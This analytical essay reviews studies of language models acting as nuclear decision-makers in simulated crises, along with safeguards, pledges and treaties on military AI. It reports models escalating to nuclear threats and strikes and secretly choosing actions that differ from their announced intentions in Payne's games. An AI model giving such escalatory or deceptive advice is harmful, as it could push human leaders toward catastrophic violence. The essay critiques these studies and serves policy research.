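In 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had five language models, including GPT-4, act as military or foreign-policy decision-makers in a simulated world. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) reports that all five escalated early on and most occasionally chose violent or nuclear action, and that 12 newer models produced similar results in 2025. A policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI cites an earlier finding, from 2021, that wargames with heavy computer automation were more likely to lead to nuclear use.

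In the best-known recent study, *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. The models played 21 games, totalling 329 turns. On each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. They could choose from 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population centres.

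Payne counted tactical nuclear use in 95% of games and threats of strategic nuclear attack in 76%. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions, even when losing. After a nuclear threat or strike, the opponent de-escalated only 25% of the time. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and in the other two cases GPT-5.2 chose a lesser step that a rule simulating accidents turned into all-out war.

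These figures depend heavily on the design of the game:

- The side that chose the more extreme action gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. Threats to destroy cities also earned less territory unless someone had already used a nuclear weapon.
- The accident rule could only make actions more extreme, never milder. At least one accident occurred in 86% of games.
- Some of the instructions strongly encouraged escalation. In one scenario, the models read that "success requires decisive nuclear action".
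- The count of tactical use includes every action at or above a certain level, and two of those actions are threats or preparations. Some of the 95% may therefore be games in which nobody used a nuclear weapon.

King's College London's summary applied the 95% figure to threats of nuclear strikes, which is the safer claim. Payne reports that at least one side made a nuclear signal in every game, and that both sides did in 95% of games.

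In Payne's most striking result, GPT-5.2 was so restrained in games without a deadline that it lost all of them, but with a deadline it escalated sharply and won 75%. The deadline was a number of turns after which the side that was behind would lose. It made waiting riskier but did not give the model less time to think, so the result does not support Johnson's fear of compressed time. Payne also notes that the games with deadlines used different scenarios, so the deadline may not explain the whole change.

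In a newer test, models made recommendations, which is closer to what SPRS and SIAS do. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, gave eight models 151 scenarios written by experts, 76 of them about escalation. The models could recommend no escalation, a conventional threat or attack, or a nuclear threat or attack. They recommended a nuclear option in 8% to 23% of answers, depending on the model, and it was usually a threat. Gemini recommended a nuclear attack more often than any other model, in 1.9% of its answers, but it was also the most likely to recommend no escalation.

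Part of the difference from Payne's results arises because each game involves many choices. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, so the two players made about 31 choices between them. If each choice had an independent 1.9% chance of being a nuclear attack, about 45% of games would include at least one. An adviser that rarely recommends nuclear use could therefore still be dangerous in a long crisis if leaders always followed its advice. The rewards in Payne's game probably account for much of the remaining difference.

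The advice was also unstable. Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times, with the options in random order, and all five answers agreed for only 43% of the escalation questions. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when they were advising North Korea. Three models chose nuclear options more often when the researchers added sentences saying the state's survival was in danger and mentioning a nuclear strike as a possible response.

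The language a model reasons in can also affect its advice. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) had models advise a nuclear-armed state against an enemy that could not retaliate. In one scenario the state was already winning and had no need to launch. Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 93% of runs when told to reason in English, and in 37% when given the same English prompt but told to reason in Japanese. GPT-5.2 launched in every English run, though it never deliberately chose all-out nuclear war in Payne's games. Touchent had made launching the winning move and presented the task as a board game, partly because some models refuse to answer direct questions about nuclear strikes. The launch rates are therefore weak evidence of what models would advise in a real crisis, but the difference between languages shows how much a small change in instructions can alter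 the advice.

Panda and Reddie (2026), who both study nuclear crises with wargames, suggest in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* that the models escalated because of the published texts they learned from. Classic works on nuclear strategy focus on threats and resolve, and governments exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons. There is much less writing on how to accept defeat or end a nuclear war early. Panda and Reddie also object that games between models provide data about models, not about how people behave in a crisis. This is a good reason not to treat Payne's results as a forecast of war, but it matters less for Johnson's argument, which depends on how both machines and people behave.

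Simulations with more realistic instructions have produced somewhat different results. RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, a commentary by Leo Keay, describes hundreds of runs that included a war between the United States and China over Taiwan in 2030. Keay gave the model material on doctrine, past crises and wargames, and made it weigh escalation against restraint. Nuclear use tended to come when one side was about to lose the conventional war in the region, and it usually stayed limited. In the flash war, by contrast, SPRS recommends a nuclear strike before the United States has lost anything.

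None of these experiments includes a leader who hears the advice and decides whether to follow it. Payne acknowledged this in an interview for Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026), saying "No one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos". The concern is that such models already advise human strategists. In the simulated games, though, a model's choice takes effect at once, as if the leader always agreed. A real president could ask why, consult generals and allies, or refuse, and would have to live with the result. To find out how much AI advice changes such decisions, researchers would need to put experienced people through the same crisis with and without an AI adviser. The aircraft-identification experiments did let people accept or reject a machine's advice, but the participants faced no consequences for mistakes.

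## What safeguards does Johnson propose, and how far have governments gone?

Johnson discusses solutions only briefly, at the end of the 2022 essay. He wants governments to keep nuclear weapon systems simple, harden them against traditional and digital threats, and separate them from conventional forces. He calls these "lofty ends" and does not discuss what they would cost.

### Simplicity, hardening and separation

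Keeping systems simple is mainly a safeguard against false warnings. Engineers can test a simple system more thoroughly, and an officer who understands how it produces an alarm is more likely to notice when something is wrong. But a state that keeps its systems simple gives up some tools that might make its warnings more accurate. Some complexity also makes a system safer. For example, a second radar can expose an error in the first. Johnson objects only to "unduly" complex systems, but does not say how much complexity is too much.

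Hardening makes catalytic escalation less likely, because a third party would find it harder to forge an alarm or disrupt a state's communications. It also eases use-it-or-lose-it pressure, because a government that expects its orders to get through after an attack can wait. But hardening costs money and often makes systems more complex, because it adds defensive software. An AI tool that searched command systems for weaknesses would itself be an attractive target for hackers.

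Separating nuclear from conventional systems is the most ambitious of the three safeguards. It would make a conventional attack less likely to seem like a threat to an enemy's nuclear forces. If a radar served only conventional air defence, bombing it would not blind the enemy to a nuclear attack. Johnson wants the separation to be physical and doctrinal, and to cover command, communications and intelligence as well as weapons.

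States share equipment between conventional and nuclear forces because it is cheaper and often works better. A satellite that detects the heat of a rocket launch can detect both conventional and nuclear missiles, so full separation would mean buying a second set of satellites or depriving conventional commanders of the warning. States would also have to replace missiles that can carry either warhead, such as those with China's DF-ZF glider, with two separate fleets. Some states may also like the ambiguity, since an enemy that can't tell which launchers are nuclear may hesitate to attack any of them. Separation reassures an enemy only if the enemy can see it, but that also shows the enemy which launchers to destroy first, which is a serious danger for a country with a small arsenal.

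The United States has shown interest in the opposite course. In October 2024 the commander of its nuclear forces said AI could allow "more effective integration of conventional and nuclear capabilities". Daryl Kimball, who directs the Arms Control Association in Washington, quoted the remark in his July 2026 speech *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*.

Johnson writes that separation would probably rule out the dual-use systems in his flash war scenario. It would stop SPRS from recommending a nuclear strike, but most of the steps toward nuclear war come earlier and involve conventional forces. A purely conventional decision-support system could still mistake China's reaction to the collision for preparation to attack, and its Chinese counterpart could still recommend bombing Guam. Separation might even make the movement of Chinese launchers more alarming,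 because nobody could think they carried conventional missiles.

None of the three principles slows down a conventional war, although Johnson's thesis is largely about speed. Kimball comes closer to addressing speed in the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026). He urges nuclear powers to move away from plans for prompt retaliation, which would give leaders time to think however fast the conventional fighting went. He also suggests talks on automated "firebreaks" in command systems, which would block AI-enabled actions that lead to nuclear escalation. Such actions would be hard to recognise. For example, the bomber flight that helps provoke the Chinese attack in the flash war is a familiar kind of signal.

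### The 2021 article's further proposals

Johnson goes further in the 2021 article. He suggests that states ban or limit AI in nuclear command and control, in launch decisions and in autonomous nuclear-armed missiles. They could also ban attacks on each other's nuclear command systems. He wants both kinds of rule in international law, perhaps under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. His list of participants omits North Korea, which he had earlier named among the states most tempted to automate.

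A ban on attacking nuclear command systems would address the same danger as separation, and might be cheaper because no systems would need rebuilding. But it would be hard to maintain while the systems remained entangled. An attacker would have to spare radars and networks that were also directing the enemy's conventional defences, and the defender would have an incentive to run more of its conventional command through the protected systems. Cyber operations pose another problem because a state that discovers an intruder in its nuclear network can't easily tell spying from preparation for sabotage.

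Kimball writes that India attacked infrastructure related to Pakistan's nuclear weapons during their 2025 war. At the time, India denied hitting Kirana Hills, a suspected nuclear storage site. The dispute shows how such a ban could fail, because the two sides would need to agree on what was hit.

Johnson would also extend confidence-building measures, such as talks and notifications between rivals, to cover deepfakes, disinformation and sabotage of information. These inflame the crisis in the flash war scenario. A trusted channel would let Beijing ask Washington whether a video was real, though it would do little about a public that already believed the video.

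Two of Johnson's proposals use AI to reduce the danger. In arms control verification, software could identify objects in satellite images of missile factories and test ranges, and flag anomalies that suggest cheating. This would work better for missiles than for the limits he proposes on AI, because satellites cannot photograph software that advises commanders. There is also less to verify since New START, the last treaty capping the American and Russian arsenals, expired in early 2026. In wargaming, AI could run many versions of a crisis to find the circumstances in which nuclear risk arises. Payne's experiments give some reason for caution, because a game's rules and instructions can strongly affect how often models escalate.

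### AI in nuclear and conventional command in 2026

Johnson wrote in 2021 that AI was not yet part of any state's nuclear targeting, command and control or launch systems, which left a "narrow window" for agreeing on rules. Five years later the situation is less clear. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, judge that nuclear uses of AI are "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon. The department is still working on some of them, such as cybersecurity for nuclear command systems, but is concentrating on planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work.

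The head of US Strategic Command, which runs the country's nuclear forces, gave a different impression in March 2026. According to Kimball's speech, the commander called AI and machine learning "now integral" to the command's mission because they help it analyse and interpret vast streams of data. The Pentagon can give nuclear AI a low priority overall while its nuclear command relies on AI for analysis. AI is not in charge of a launch in either account, but Johnson worries about this kind of analytical use.

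In early warning, people still interpret the sensor data. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, describes existing American systems as semi-automated and gives two examples of attempts to add AI. In 2024 the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing software for the US Space Force that would use an object's speed, shape and altitude to reduce false missile tracks. More recently, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit announced plans for technology that would combine satellite, radar and other intelligence and find connections that analysts might miss. Kimball writes that China and Russia are also racing to add AI to nuclear command, but much less is public about their systems.

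The use of AI in conventional warfare is further along. Scharre and Depp report that the Pentagon used AI for intelligence analysis and planning in the 2026 war with Iran. Agahi adds that AI helped identify potential targets.

During the war, a 28 February strike on an elementary school in Minab killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children, according to Agahi. Agahi uses the strike to illustrate the danger of acting on AI assessments without checking the intelligence behind them, but whether AI contributed to it is disputed.

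The strike is poor evidence of automation bias, since flawed intelligence could have misled an analyst working without AI. A human's final approval would not rule out the software as a cause either, because that person might have relied on its output.

### Pledges, laws and talks

In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Scharre and Depp call this "a valuable first step" but say much work remains. The statement is political and binds neither country. It also covers only the launch decision, so both sides can still use AI for warning, analysis and advice.

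The United States has put a similar principle into domestic law. Section 1638 of its defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025 makes it US policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards. These include the working of the weapons, the validation of messages from commanders, and the requirement for positive human action in carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. The policy covers somewhat more than the launch decision, but it does not cover the advice a president hears beforehand. It is also weaker than a prohibition because it is only a statement of policy.

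The UN General Assembly's resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), is broader in scope, covering nuclear command, control and communications as a whole. The Assembly demanded human "control and oversight" until states eliminate nuclear weapons. That could cover AI advice inside a nuclear command system, though not a conventional system like SPRS. But General Assembly resolutions of this kind do not bind states, and the states that matter most did not support this one. A United Nations press release gives the vote as 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea voted against. China must have abstained, since RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* (2026) reports that every nuclear weapon state either opposed the resolution or abstained.

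At the committee stage, a broader resolution on military AI passed by 166 to 5, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. The nuclear resolution passed by 115 to 8, with 44 abstentions. Many governments were evidently more willing to support a general resolution on military AI than one focused on nuclear command.

*UN conference warns nuclear nations against AI use* (Lederer, 2026) reports that 75 countries committed to abolishing nuclear weapons called on the nuclear powers in December 2026 to keep these weapons under human control. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference. UN talks on autonomous weapons that November ended in a watered-down agreement because of opposition from the United States, Russia and other big arms producers, according to *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (CNA,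 2026). The agreement left open whether future measures would be legally binding. This is discouraging for Johnson's hope of new international law.

Talks between the United States and China have moved faster. After Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, the two countries agreed to hold a regular AI dialogue and set up a communication channel for AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). Berkowitz (2026) reported that the White House expected the two sides to meet for the dialogue by November, in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. The two militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible".

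These arrangements do not restrict decision support or launch decisions. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs, but cited analysts who thought the new working groups could help stop disputes from escalating. The military memorandum may be the most useful part. In the flash war, nobody in either capital contacts the other between the collision and the recommendation of a nuclear strike. A working line between the two militaries would make contact possible, if someone answered quickly enough.

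Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that both sides agreed no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Unlike the 2024 statement, the agreement Bessent described covers conventional operations, but he did not specifically mention nuclear weapons. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that neither side had explained how the agreement would work.

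Even a binding pledge would not address Johnson's main concern. Humans authorise every attack in his flash war scenario, so both governments could have kept the 2024 and 2026 pledges and still fought the war. Kimball considers a "human in the loop" necessary but insufficient, because governments have not agreed on what the term means and have no way to hold each other to account.

### Why a state might break its pledge

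A government may also see an advantage in giving up human control. A threat to launch a nuclear attack on a country that can retaliate is hard to believe, because carrying it out would be suicidal. Automation could make the threat believable by taking the choice away from the leader who would otherwise back down.

*Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) describes an experiment that tested this idea on British members of parliament and the general public. In the scenario, Russia invades Estonia and threatens NATO countries such as the United Kingdom with nuclear attack if they help Estonia. When Russia had automated the threat, participants found it more credible and were more willing to back down.

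Horowitz argued earlier that states with a secure second strike have little reason to automate in dangerous ways, but this assumes they want to deter or survive an attack. A state that wants to take territory and keep others from interfering may be tempted to automate dangerously even if its own forces are perfectly safe.

The evidence is limited because participants were reacting to a story, and the MPs did not have to live with the consequences of standing firm or giving way. They also learned of the automation from the scenario, whereas a real Russia would have to convince NATO that the system existed and that nobody in Moscow could switch it off. If it succeeded, its own survival would also depend on software that might malfunction. The study is therefore stronger evidence of a possible motive for automation than of a government's willingness to act on it.

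A state could keep a loosely worded pledge of human control and still use a system like Perimetr. As Schwartz and Horowitz describe it, Perimetr passed launch authority to a lower-level official if it detected a nuclear attack and lost contact with Soviet leaders, so a human still made the decision.

### Fail-safe reviews and better warning

Governments can reduce some of the danger without trusting a rival. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* calls for every nuclear-armed state to carry out fail-safe reviews that consider AI. These are regular, comprehensive and independent examinations of how to protect nuclear and related systems from accidental, inadvertent or unauthorised use.

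Earlier reviewers could assume that systems mostly behave as designed, that engineers can test them adequately and that human judgement remains central. AI weakens all three assumptions. Commercial firms develop much of it outside direct government control. Few of the people who build advanced models understand nuclear operations, and many nuclear operators do not understand advanced AI.

A review of this kind can cover decision support, which the pledges mostly do not address. Reviewers could ask where an AI assessment enters the chain of advice, whether officers have time to question it, and what happens if it is wrong. They could also require logs, which nobody kept in the flash war. But a review can only examine one side's systems, and the danger in Johnson's story comes from how two systems react to each other. Governments would also probably keep the findings secret, so a rival would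 have little reason to feel safer.

There is also a good case for adding AI to early warning, though this conflicts with the principle of simplicity. Agahi describes how software could compare the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles, or look for unusual readings that suggest a broken sensor. Technical failures have caused several nuclear false alarms, so these checks could remove a source of danger.

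In the earlier illustration of a warning system, only 9% of alarms in quiet times were real. If AI cut false alarms by 90% without missing more attacks, about half of those alarms would be real. Leaders would face far fewer false alarms but have more reason to believe each alarm. Whether that made them safer would depend on how they responded to these alarms.

A filter that dismisses false alarms might also dismiss a real attack, so China, which has worried more about missing a strike than about false alarms, might not want one. Agahi points out that detecting a launch is easier than judging whether it is a genuine threat, which requires political and military context that the software may lack. Using AI to check sensors for faults seems a safer first step than using it to assess an enemy's intentions for a president.
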